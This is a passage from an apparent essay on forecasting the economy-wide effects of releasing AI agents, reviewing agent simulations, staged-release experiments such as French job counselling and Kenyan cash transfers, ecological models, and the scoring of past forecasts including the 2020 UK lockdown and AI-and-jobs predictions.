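Someone who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that rich agents stay rich and poor agents stay poor. The last row comes from a single run, but the correlation was lower in every 12-week run than in any two-week run. Extrapolating the initial rate of decline from the short runs would also have given the wrong answer, a correlation of about 0.62 after 26 weeks.

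In the longest run, inequality rose slightly for two weeks, fell until about week 10 and then levelled off. The tourist and grant experiments therefore ended while the town was probably still adjusting to its starting values. The comparisons between conditions are fair because all the runs were at the same stage, but a settled town might respond differently.

Replacing Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, changed all eight outcomes the researchers compared, each in the same direction across all nine matched seeds. Median wealth was 23% lower, and 62% more agents moved between wealth fifths. Failed economic actions were more than twice as common, so the new model may have both made different economic choices and been worse at operating the simulation.

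Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. But this comparison had only six matched seeds, so the statistical test could detect a change only if all six pairs moved in the same direction. Median wealth was 4% lower without memory, which could be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

The researchers also tried a second arrangement of agents and places, which should have made no difference. Wealth and inequality stayed about the same, but agents took 9% more actions and their economic actions failed 15.5% less often. Both differences were statistically significant. Changes of that size are therefore weak evidence of a meaningful effect, but most of the effects of swapping the model were much larger.

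Indirect effects could hardly spread through conversation. Invitations to talk failed about 97% of the time, mainly because the platform limited the number of conversations, so workers had little chance to tell one another about a better-paid job or bargain with an owner. Before concluding that an effect does not spread, a forecaster should check that the simulation allows it to spread.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

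Agents can also distort a market through the way they choose between offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft tested this by simulating markets for restaurant meals and building work, with agents acting for both buyers and sellers. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

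Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid. A purchase was worth twice the usual price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. Consumer welfare was the total value of the purchases minus the prices paid.

Because the researchers had created all the customers and businesses, they could calculate the best possible result. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to it when the search tool gave them the three best matches. When the agents had to write their own searches, they did worse, but still better than a shopper who always chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the other requirements.

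Longer lists of search results made the agents choose worse. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business replied first, choosing the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although the smallest was 4.5 times. If real shopping agents all behaved this way, their mistakes would not average out.

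The experiment measured how agents choose, which affects businesses directly. Bansal and colleagues expect that businesses would respond by investing in faster replies instead of better products. The experiment could not show this because neither side learned from earlier sales. To find the net effect, researchers would have to let businesses adjust over many rounds. If all the businesses became faster, they would have paid for speed without keeping an advantage.

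Much stronger models have replaced the ones in this experiment, so its percentages are probably out of date. The software is free to use, so a forecaster can repeat the tests with the agents that a company plans to release.

### The problem of validation

Even a careful simulation can be wrong about the real world. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate human social behaviour. In 22 of them, the main check was subjective, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable, and in 15 of those it was the only check. Some studies asked a language model to judge the results, and most relied on a single run.

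Larooij and Törnberg set out three minimum requirements for checking a simulation. The check must test the outcome or mechanism the simulation is meant to explain. The evidence must come from human data or from experimental benchmarks registered in advance. The results must hold over several runs and, where possible, when the settings change.

They argue that language models may make simulations harder to validate than older ones, in which agents followed simple rules. Tracing why a model made a given choice is almost impossible. Models can exaggerate stereotypes about the people they imitate, or repeat published findings from their training data. They can also behave erratically in unfamiliar situations, which is a particular problem when forecasting a release with no precedent.

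Repeated runs are expensive too. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that one run with 100 agents cost $5 with a cheap model in June 2025 and $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $100,000 with the better model.

Regmi and colleagues offer their audited accounts as an answer to this critique. The audit is valuable, but Larooij and Törnberg regard internal checks as evidence that a simulation is consistent, not that it resembles the world. The town study does compare its agents with human data on spending from a windfall, and the agents behaved very differently from people.

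Other researchers have responded by comparing simulations with real behaviour. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, for example, tests simulated users against what real users did. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that even good individual agents do not make a simulation valid. It argues that a simulation used to explore unknown situations must have plausible mechanisms. A simulated town could match last year's sales and still respond wrongly to a release, for instance if its business owners never changed their prices.

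In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) accept the need for realism but add that results must survive small changes in design. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents' instructions described the same personality either in a paragraph or in bullet points.

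With GPT-5.2, the bullet points reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap between formats was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek would have missed the effect of format. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had little effect.

Some changes to a simulation ought to affect its result. Ye and colleagues found that a simulated social network became more of an echo chamber when like-minded users had more connections at the start, which helps researchers see where their conclusion applies. But if a conclusion depends on bullet points, it may be a product of the software. Ye and colleagues suggest modest checks for a simulation used only to generate ideas and the most demanding checks for one used to guide policy.

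### Agents as themselves and agents as people

The validation critique applies most directly when a language model simulates a person. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies that did not aim to reproduce human behaviour. In Magentic Marketplace, the simulated shopping agents represent real shopping agents, so it doesn't matter whether a person would also take the first offer. The model, its instructions and the market have to match those in the real release.

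The distinction also affects how to interpret sensitivity to wording. If a company's shopping agent becomes less cooperative when its instructions use bullet points, that is a property of the product, so the forecaster should test the exact instructions the company will use. If a simulated shopkeeper does the same, the result is weak evidence about real shopkeepers.

*From Heard to Lived Opinions* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate twenty households that decided how much to work and spend, and exchanged opinions about the economy. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times, for 150 steps each, and discarded the first ten steps of each run to remove start-up effects. Poorer households usually worked more and spent less. This is plausible, but it does not show that the size of their response was realistic.

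The simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues also sets prices differently from the town study. Its formula raises the price whenever demand exceeds production, whereas in the simulated Pokhara a price changes only if an owner decides to change it. A forecast from either would depend heavily on this design choice, so forecasters have to use data on real shops to estimate how quickly shops change their prices.

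The town study is best read as evidence about agents. Its finding that agents hoard a windfall is a poor prediction of what people would do with a grant, but it could matter if people let similar agents manage their money. Swapping the model had a large effect, so the finding may not apply to other agents.

To simulate a release into a human economy, a forecaster needs to include both the agents and the people they will affect, and to check each part separately.

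| Part of the simulation | What it has to match | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Released agents | The product people will use | Run the same model, instructions and tools |
| Residents | Real people and firms | Compare their responses with data from past changes |
| Market rules | How real buyers and sellers find each other, agree prices and pay | Compare with records of real transactions |

The residents can follow rules based on past data instead of running on language models. Such rules need less computing power and are easier to inspect, though they may miss new ways of responding to agents. The forecaster can test the residents before adding any agents, for example by checking whether a simulated rise in tourism changes wages about as much as a real one did. If it doesn't, the simulation will probably also be wrong about how agents affect wages.

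## Releasing in stages and measuring the net effect

When a company releases its agents in some towns before others, forecasters can measure how real people and firms respond, which no simulation can do. But the measurement includes indirect effects only if the forecaster compares the right groups.

### Why an ordinary trial misses indirect effects

In an ordinary randomized trial, researchers give a treatment to some people chosen at random and compare them with a control group made up of the rest. This works only if the treatment does not affect the control group. Suppose a company gives an AI sales agent to half the bakeries in a town, and those bakeries then sell more than the others. If some of their new customers came from the bakeries without an agent, the trial counts each of those customers twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other, even though the town may not be buying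 any more bread.

Spillovers, which are effects on people or firms that did not receive the treatment, can also make a trial understate a benefit. If the bakeries with agents hire more staff, who spend their wages all over town, the control group gains too and the difference between the groups shrinks.

### Varying the share that gets agents

The remedy is to randomize twice. Researchers first randomly choose what share of each town's bakeries will get an agent, then randomly choose which bakeries get one. Towns where no bakery gets an agent show what would have happened without the release. In this invented example, average sales in those towns are set at 100.

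| Share of bakeries with an agent | Sales with an agent | Sales without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 113 | 97 | 101 |
| 75% | 107 | 91 | 103 |

Bakeries with an agent sell 16 more than their neighbours in both kinds of town, and an ordinary trial would report only that gap. If a share *p* of bakeries have an agent, the change in average sales is

*p* × (gap between the two groups) + (change for bakeries without an agent).

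With 75% of bakeries using an agent, this is 0.75 × 16 − 9 = +3. If sales in both groups keep falling at this rate as the share of bakeries with an agent rises, bakeries will average 104 once all of them have one. The net effect of a full release would then be a gain of 4, a quarter of the gain estimated from the ordinary trial.

These trials need many towns, because a spillover affects a whole town at once. If average bakery sales typically differ by 5% between towns for unrelated reasons, 20 towns of each kind give a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is enough to detect the loss of 9 points but not the loss of 3. Surveying more bakeries in the same 40 towns would hardly help.

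### Job-search help in France

The French government tested job-search help in this way from 2007. It paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Each graduate had a dedicated adviser, who was supposed to meet them weekly and look for suitable vacancies. For *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly chose which market would offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible graduates.

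Eight months later, unemployed graduates who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates in the same areas who had not. But the graduates who had not been offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas where nobody got help. Most of the apparent benefit was therefore displacement, and people offered help were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job than they would have been without the programme. By 12 months, even the difference within areas had disappeared.

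Only about a third of those offered help took it, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect of receiving it. A comparison within areas suggests that, for every 1,000 people counselled, 57 found long-term jobs because of the programme, while a comparison with areas that had no programme suggests 36. For every 1,000 graduates counselled, there were also about 2,300 eligible graduates who were not, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on a job because of the programme. The point estimate is a net loss of 12 jobs, although the true effect could easily be zero or a small gain.

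The 48 may be too low, because the researchers had no data on ineligible job seekers. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, and the others could have lost jobs to them too.

The study could not show that displacement grew with the share of graduates treated, partly because raising that share from 25% to 75% of those eligible changed the treated share of all young job seekers by less than 10 points. A trial of agents could fail in the same way if researchers measured agent use within one trade and left out everyone else who competes for the same customers.

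The displacement depended heavily on the state of the job market. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports that in the most competitive markets (places with high unemployment during the 2008 recession), graduates without counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than those in untreated areas. Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement elsewhere. They found displacement among men but not women, which they had not expected and could not fully explain.

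They theorize that firms create too few new jobs to absorb everyone who starts searching more effectively. An AI agent that finds vacancies and applies for them for its user would do much of what the counsellors did. A trial that compared its users only with other job seekers in the same city would probably overstate its benefits, especially in a recession.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

Spillovers had the opposite sign in an experiment in rural Kenya, described in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022). A charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. In the peak year, the transfers equaled over 15% of local output in the villages that received them. The researchers divided 653 villages into 68 groups. In about half the groups, two-thirds of the villages received transfers, and in the rest one-third did. In these villages,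 every household with a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty, got the money.

About 18 months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have otherwise. Recipients had spent much of their money at local shops and workshops, whose owners and workers then had more to spend. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, so nearly all of the increase was real.

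The usual comparison, between villages with and without transfers, gave an estimated gain of $294 in recipients' yearly spending. Egger and colleagues estimated the gain at $339, with a standard error of $109, after also allowing for money paid to nearby villages. The average village had seven others within two kilometres, so transfers also affected villages that received none.

The researchers also compared their measurement with a calculation from direct effects. They estimated that households spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on things produced locally. That becomes income for other local people, who spend 76% of it locally in turn, and so on. The total is

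0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2.

This is a sum over paths like the one in the freelancer example. It implies that each dollar transferred would raise local output by about $3.20. The increase measured from two separate sets of data on spending and income was about $2.50. The prediction was close, but the standard error was $1.40, so the measurement was also compatible with predictions between about zero and $5.

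The same calculation shows how much one wrong response in a simulation can distort a forecast. The agents in the simulated town in Nepal spent only about 4% of their grant in 13 days. If Kenyan households had spent as little, each dollar would have added about four cents to output instead of $2.50.

The results in France and Kenya probably differed because Kenya had more spare capacity. French graduates competed for a limited number of jobs, whereas the average Kenyan business outside farming served only 1.9 customers an hour and could sell more without hiring anyone. Before a release of agents, a forecaster could ask whether the affected firms have idle staff and equipment. If they do, extra demand from the agents' users is more likely to help other people than to displace them.

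Miguel (2025), one of the economists behind the Kenyan study, describes a growing number of experiments on this scale in developing countries. Most of the effects in Kenya were within two kilometres, and few French job seekers moved to another area for work, so the researchers could mostly treat places as separate markets. That will be harder in trials of shopping agents, because an agent can move an order from a local shop to a warehouse 500 kilometres away. For goods sold online, it may be better to vary the share of agents by type of product, for example by letting them buy garden tools but not kitchenware.

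### When towns respond in opposite directions

A trial with enough towns can still mislead a forecaster who looks only at the average. In one repetition of an ecology experiment, a species can respond to a sustained disturbance in the direction opposite to the expected one. Attayde and Hansson cite earlier work showing that this can weaken the average response and lead researchers to conclude that nothing happened.

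Their own experiment with perch shows how a standard test can miss large responses. They compared each of the four enclosures with fish to each of the four without, which gave 16 estimates of the effect on every kind of plankton. After 14 days, two algae had the largest typical changes, an increase in *Snowella* and a decrease in *Ankyra*. But the estimates varied so much that the probability of a positive effect was 75% for *Snowella* and 22% for *Ankyra*. Neither effect would have been significantly different from zero in a standard test. Two weeks later, the increase in *Snowella* was clear, while the decrease in *Ankyra* was still just short of the 90% threshold.

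Some of the variation may have been due to chance. The direction was easier to judge for broader groups. After 28 days, it was unclear for 76% of the narrowest groups, most of them single genera, and 62% of the broader ones, but clear for both total algae and total zooplankton.

Suppose a staged release brings agents to some towns first, and they raise shop sales by 10% in half of those towns and lower them by 10% in the other half. The average effect is zero, but if sales normally vary by 5% between towns, they will vary by about 11% between the towns with agents. Comparing the spread in towns with and without agents can therefore reveal effects that cancel out in the average. The forecaster can then look for what distinguishes the towns that gained from those that lost, as Crépon and colleagues did with unemployment. It is safest to choose the possible explanations before seeing the results,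 because if enough are tried, one will fit by chance.

### Predicting the next stage from the last two

Once a first stage has settled, its results can help predict larger ones. Liang (2026), in *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, proved a result about this for Lotka–Volterra systems, the standard models of interacting species. In these models, the growth rate of species *i* per individual is

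*r*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>,

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is the abundance of species *j*, *A*<sub>ij</sub> is its effect on species *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the growth rate species *i* would have if every effect were zero. When the system has settled, this rate is zero for every surviving species.

Now change anything about a single species, such as its growth, its limits on itself or its response to others. The equations of all the other species stay the same, and each is linear. With *n* species, that leaves *n* − 1 linear equations for *n* unknown abundances, and the solutions lie on a straight line:

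**x** = **x**<sub>0</sub> + *s* **b**.

Here **x**<sub>0</sub> is the original steady state, and **b** is the list of net effects of a press on the changed species. The number *s* depends on the type and size of the change. Unlike the net-effects calculation for small changes, this holds for changes of any size, as long as no species dies out or arrives.

Two settled states are enough to draw the line without estimating the interaction matrix. In this invented example, only the delivery firms in a region get agents, and the numbers are each group's sales.

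| | Delivery firms | Restaurants | Grocers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| After the first stage | 110 | 206 | 77 |
| After the second stage | 125 (measured) | 215 (predicted) | 72.5 (predicted) |

For each extra unit of delivery sales, restaurants gain 0.6 and grocers lose 0.3. The line does not show how far the economy will move along it, so the forecaster still has to measure or predict delivery sales at the second stage. Because every change to the delivery firms moves the economy along the same line, an earlier change, such as an old fuel subsidy for those firms, could supply the second point before anyone releases an agent.

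The line bends when a species goes extinct or a new one arrives, which often happens after large changes. Liang varied one interaction in random simulated communities by up to three times the strength of a species' limit on itself. In 92% of the 93 usable cases, at least one species disappeared or arrived along the way. In an economy, the equivalent would be a whole type of firm disappearing or a new type appearing.

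A bend can also be a useful sign that a group nobody is monitoring has disappeared, for example when restaurants and grocers move in proportion for several stages and then no longer do.

The path curves if the other species respond nonlinearly. In one of Liang's examples, the effects of two species levelled off as those species became common, and the path deviated from a straight line by 1% to 7%. The result has so far been checked only in simulations, and firms may not follow Lotka–Volterra equations.

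A more serious problem with AI agents is that a release can change many actors at once. If it changes the equations of two groups separately, the possible outcomes form a plane. The forecaster then needs three settled states to find the plane and has to measure two groups to predict the rest. If a general-purpose agent changes how every group behaves, the outcome can lie in any direction, and the forecaster can't infer anything certain about it from earlier stages.

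A single line could still work if the forecaster treats the agents as the changed species. Each new agent would have to affect every group exactly as the previous one did, without changing how the groups affect one another. That is unlikely over a wide range of agent numbers, but a third stage can test it. If the third outcome lies far from the line through the first two, the forecaster should not use that line to predict a fourth.

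### Following AI coding tools from code to users

AI coding tools are already widely used, so researchers can trace their effects from one step to the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on their use of AI. They compared developers who started using the tools with similar developers, and counted their commits, which are saved changes to code.

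Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. Software releases rose by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the weakening to work that people still have to do before software can be released. They estimate that a 1% fall in the cost of AI work relative to human work raises the relative amount of AI work by only about 0.25%. This makes AI and human work even poorer substitutes than the "hard to replace" product in the earlier example of how productivity gains affect total output. A forecaster who assumed that 180% more commits would mean 180% more software would have overestimated the increase at the next step by a factor of six.

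The usage figures suggest that new apps mainly compete with one another and with older apps for the same users. This would be displacement, as among the French graduates, and a study that followed only the developers who adopted the tools could not have detected it. But the figures could also mean that few people have found the new apps yet.

The study was not a randomized trial, and developers may adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy project, which would make its effect look larger than it is. The paper also dates from May 2026, and newer agents may do more of the testing and reviewing that held releases back. The method is still useful for other agents. For a sales agent, the links could be the offers it sends, the orders it wins, the firm's total sales and the sales of the whole market. Measuring all four would show where the effect shrinks and whether market sales are growing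 at all.

### What a staged release cannot show

Some effects hardly appear until most of a market has agents. In German markets with two petrol stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, but only when both stations used pricing software. If a trial gave the software to a random 25% of stations, both stations would have it in only about 6% of these markets, and the average increase would be 0.2 cents. Multiplying this by four to predict the effect of a full release would give 0.8 cents, a quarter of the true figure. Including markets where 75% or 100% of stations have the software would reveal the mistake. For a national release, it may be impossible to test such a high share without releasing the agents almost everywhere.

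Comparing towns also removes any effect they all share. If agents in half the country's towns push down the national price of flour, bakeries in the other half benefit just as much, so the difference between the two halves is zero. Wages, interest rates and taxes can spread an effect in the same way. The Kenyan transfers were less than 0.1% of national output and came from foreign donors, so they had no noticeable effect on any of these. Egger and colleagues warn that a national programme might not have similar results, particularly if the government paid for it by printing money.

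People may also behave differently if they know that a trial will end. A freelancer who expects the agents to be withdrawn in six months has little reason to retrain, and a shop can live off its savings until then. Even a permanent staged release allows a comparison only until the last towns get agents, so effects that appear later will have no control group.

A small trial in normal times is unlikely to show what happens when every copy of an agent fails or makes the same mistake at once. If the agents in a twenty-town trial stopped working, those towns could cope by buying from their neighbours. After a wider release, they could not do this if their neighbours' agents had stopped working too.

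## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

When forecasters cannot measure an effect with a staged release, they have to rely on calculation. The best evidence on whether to trust the calculation is how accurate similar forecasts have been for lakes and economies.

### Scoring a forecast of net effects

A forecast based on direct effects alone is a natural benchmark for a net-effect forecast. If including the indirect effects does not reduce the error, the interaction matrix was not worth building. The figures in this invented example are percentage changes in a region where agents have arrived, relative to similar regions without agents.

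| Trade | Direct effect alone | Forecast net effect | Measured net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| Client firms | +6 | +5 | +4 |
| Bookkeepers | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Training colleges | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Cafés | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The forecast gets four of the five directions right. Its average error is 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 for a forecast of the direct effects alone and 1.8 for a forecast of no change. Its skill is therefore 1 − 1.0/1.4 = 0.29 against the direct-effects forecast and 1 − 1.0/1.8 = 0.44 against the no-change forecast.

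These scores don't show that the forecast's boldest claim was wrong. It predicted that bookkeepers would gain even though agents take work from them, but bookkeepers lost. Forecasters should count predicted reversals like this one separately, because predicting them takes a matrix, while anyone can predict that a trade will shrink when agents compete with it.

Directions need a benchmark too. If a share *p* of the predicted directions is right, and a simple rule gets a share *b* right, the skill is

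(*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

If always predicting a decline is right 70% of the time, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time has a skill of only 0.33. Some measured changes will be too small to have a clear direction. The forecaster should set a cutoff for these beforehand and leave out every case below it, because it is tempting to leave out only the ones that count against the forecast.

### Before or after the event

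Researchers cannot adjust a forecast to fit an outcome that has not happened yet, but when they run a model afterwards, they may unintentionally adjust the groups and links until the result looks sensible. If they fit the model to the outcome, a match shows only that the model can reproduce it. A matrix for 12 groups has 144 entries, so many different matrices would give the right direction for all 12 groups.

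Running a model after the events can still test it fairly if its inputs come from independent sources and nobody changes them after seeing the score. But readers usually have to trust that nobody changed them.

### The peacock bass, 40 years later

The test of the newcomer formula on Gatun Lake belongs in this category. Peacock bass reached the lake in 1967, according to *100‐year time series reveal little morphological change following impoundment and predator invasion*, and Aufderheide and colleagues ran their model 46 years later, in 2013.

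Nine of the 12 predicted directions matched what ecologists had observed. Guessing each direction by coin toss would do at least that well about 7% of the time. But at least seven of the 12 groups declined, so predicting that a new predator would harm every group would have been right at least seven times. The formula's skill relative to that rule is at most (9 − 7)/(12 − 7) = 0.4.

| Group | Predicted | Observed | Suspected cause of the error |
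|---|---|---|---|
| Black tern | Increase | Decrease | Overestimated how much two rival predators would suffer from the loss of shared prey |
| Sailfin molly and mosquito fish | Increase | Decrease | Misjudged how much the prey of herons and kingfishers would benefit from the decline of tetras |
| Blackbelt cichlid | Decrease | Increase | The same |

The suspected causes are guesses that Aufderheide and colleagues made after seeing the errors.

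In 1973, Thomas Zaret and Robert Paine, the ecologists who first studied the bass invasion of Gatun Lake, wrote that they expected "an eventual return to some form of equilibrium" (quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *The Freshwater Bullies of Gatun Lake*). More than 40 years later, researchers went back to one arm of the lake and caught only three of the 12 native fish species that Zaret and Paine had recorded there before the bass arrived, UPI (2016) reported.

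That forecast can't be scored, although it sounds like a failed one, because a lake that has lost most of its native fish and stopped changing is also in "some form of equilibrium". To make it testable, Zaret and Paine would have had to say which species would return, and by when.

The lake has since changed again. After engineers expanded the Panama Canal in 2016, marine fish rose from 26% to 76% of the lake's fish by weight, according to the Berlin research institute IGB. Even an accurate matrix of the old freshwater community would no longer show which species eat which.

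### Removing a species

Forecasting the size of an effect may be easier than the Gatun result suggests, at least when the effect passes through feeding. In *Simple prediction of interaction strengths in complex food webs* (2009), Berlow, Dunne and colleagues simulated 600 food webs of 10 to 30 species. They removed one species at a time and measured the effect on each of the others, 254,032 effects in all. They then checked which of 90 features of the species, links and webs best predicted those effects.

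Three features were enough to predict well how removing one species affected another: the total weight of each species' population and the body size of the species removed. A forecaster could observe all three without measuring any links between species. Predictions were on average more accurate in larger food webs, though Iles and Novak later found that adding links improved accuracy but adding species did not.

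Berlow and colleagues also applied their formulas to an existing field experiment with whelks, sea snails that eat mussels. Where there were no barnacles, the formulas accounted for a little under half of the variation in the whelks' effect on mussels. Barnacles added effects that did not come from feeding, and the gap between the formulas' predictions and the results indicated the direction and size of these effects.

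An economy has no known equivalent of body size, so the formulas do not apply to it, but the gap between forecast and outcome can be used in the same way. A forecaster who predicts the effects of agents from payments alone could treat the errors as a measure of everything that payments leave out, such as reputation or fear of being replaced.

Some outcomes come from processes that nobody thought to include in the forecast. In a 2008 paper in the journal *Ecology*, Daniel Doak and colleagues surveyed well-established field ecologists about major surprises, meaning large, unexpected changes in a species' abundance with a previously unsuspected cause. Most had encountered at least one in their careers. The survey shows that such surprises are common enough to plan for, though it doesn't give a failure rate, because it counted ecologists and not forecasts. Doak and colleagues doubted that better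 statistics would eliminate these surprises.

### The British lockdown of 2020

The clearest success comes from economics. On 21 May 2020, two months into Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) predicted how far second-quarter output would fall below its level at the end of 2019. The Office for National Statistics later estimated the fall at 22.1%.

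| Forecast made in May 2020 | Predicted fall | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | 21.5% | 0.6 |
| Median of institutions and financial firms | 16.6% | 5.5 |
| Bank of England | 30% | 7.9 |

Their model divided the economy into 55 industries and advanced one day at a time. The direct effect of the lockdown on an industry's workforce was

(1 − share of work that people can do at home) × (1 − share of the industry classed as essential).

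In the model, an industry loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of its labour if people can do 40% of its work at home and half of the industry is essential. The model also reduces demand for things people avoid in a pandemic, such as restaurant meals and travel.

The model then used a table of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how these losses spread. A standard Leontief model assumes that every input is indispensable. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals, so it would wrongly predict that closing restaurants stops steel production. Industry analysts were therefore surveyed on whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. In the model that used their answers, steelmakers stopped production without iron or energy but continued without restaurants.

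In *In and out of lockdown* (2021), the same researchers asked how much of their success was luck. They combined six versions of the lockdown's direct effects with five assumptions about which inputs firms could do without. Two of the 30 combinations predicted that output would fall by about half. The other 28 were off by up to about 10 percentage points in either direction, so a different but defensible choice could have made their forecast worse than the Bank of England's.

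The forecast was accurate partly by luck. It relied on a list of essential industries based on Italy's, which worked better than a literal reading of the British rules, apparently because many British firms closed without being ordered to. When Pichler and colleagues reran the original assumptions with better inventory data and a few other changes, the error grew to 2.5 points. That figure is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy, and it is still less than half the median forecaster's error.

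The forecast was much less accurate for individual industries, with an average error of about 14 points. Even the version they preferred in hindsight put car production at 63% of its normal level and air transport at about half. Car production actually fell to slightly above 20%, and air transport to 3%. The forecast did not account for car plants closing voluntarily or running short of imported parts, and it assumed that business travel would continue.

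The same version did capture some indirect effects. Public administration and a group of scientific and technical services each lost 3% of their labour or less to the lockdown. Public administration barely shrank, but the scientific services fell to about 75% of normal because their business customers bought less. The model reproduced this difference, as well as the recovery of cement and similar materials in June, when builders, who buy almost half of that industry's output, went back to work.

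### Why the lockdown forecast was possible

Pichler and colleagues knew what the shock was because the government had announced it, and they could estimate its direct effects from existing data on jobs. Statisticians had already measured the network of purchases between industries. More than half of the quarter was over when the forecast appeared, so firms had little time left to find new suppliers, change their prices or go out of business. Pichler and colleagues limited the comparison to six months, partly because a firm can do without "non-critical" inputs only for a while.

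A release of agents meets few of these conditions. Nobody knows in advance how much work the agents will take on, the effects may take years to appear, and firms will change their suppliers in the meantime. The network data are the exception, since tables of purchases between industries already exist.

An outage is a closer match. If a large provider's agents stopped working for two weeks, the shock would be sudden and obvious, and firms would have little time to adapt. Researchers could prepare by repeating the survey with agents as the input, asking whether each industry could continue production if its agents were unavailable for two weeks. The answers would be out of date within a year or so, but each round would cost little compared with measuring a whole matrix.

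### Forecasts about AI and jobs

Far fewer forecasts of AI's effects on jobs have been checked against outcomes, partly because most are not due yet. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The forecast has a size and a date, May 2030, but it does not define an entry-level job or include a probability, and the word "could" makes it consistent with almost any outcome.

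In 2026, Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, warned that unemployment among that year's college graduates could be the highest in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at US survey data for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

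What Fink feared had not happened by the end of August. But Fink did not say how likely it was, and someone who gave it a 20% chance would not have been wrong.

Other studies do find effects on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records up to September 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while that of experienced workers was stable. (The figure is from the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which its authors revised in August 2026.)

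The 16% decline is not comparable with Amodei's 50%. Most of it came before he made the forecast, and the figure measures a gap between occupations rather than the number of jobs lost. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a less exposed occupation at the same firm, the more exposed group shrinks and the less exposed group grows. That person therefore adds to the gap twice, just as customers who switched bakeries were counted twice in the sales-agent trial.

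That could also explain how both American studies can be right. Young people may be losing jobs in exposed occupations but finding others, which would leave their unemployment rate unchanged. The direct effect on an occupation would then be large and the net effect on graduates' unemployment small, though some graduates might be earning less. Neither study checked this by following individuals from one occupation to another.

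European evidence fits the same pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that firms' permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not clearly differ from that at other firms. The ifo Institute in Munich reports in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) that early-career employment is falling in exposed occupations while overall employment is stable.

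Studies differ on whether firms are adjusting to AI mainly through pay or employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude to measure exposure. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but detected no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found most of the adjustment in employment and little in pay.

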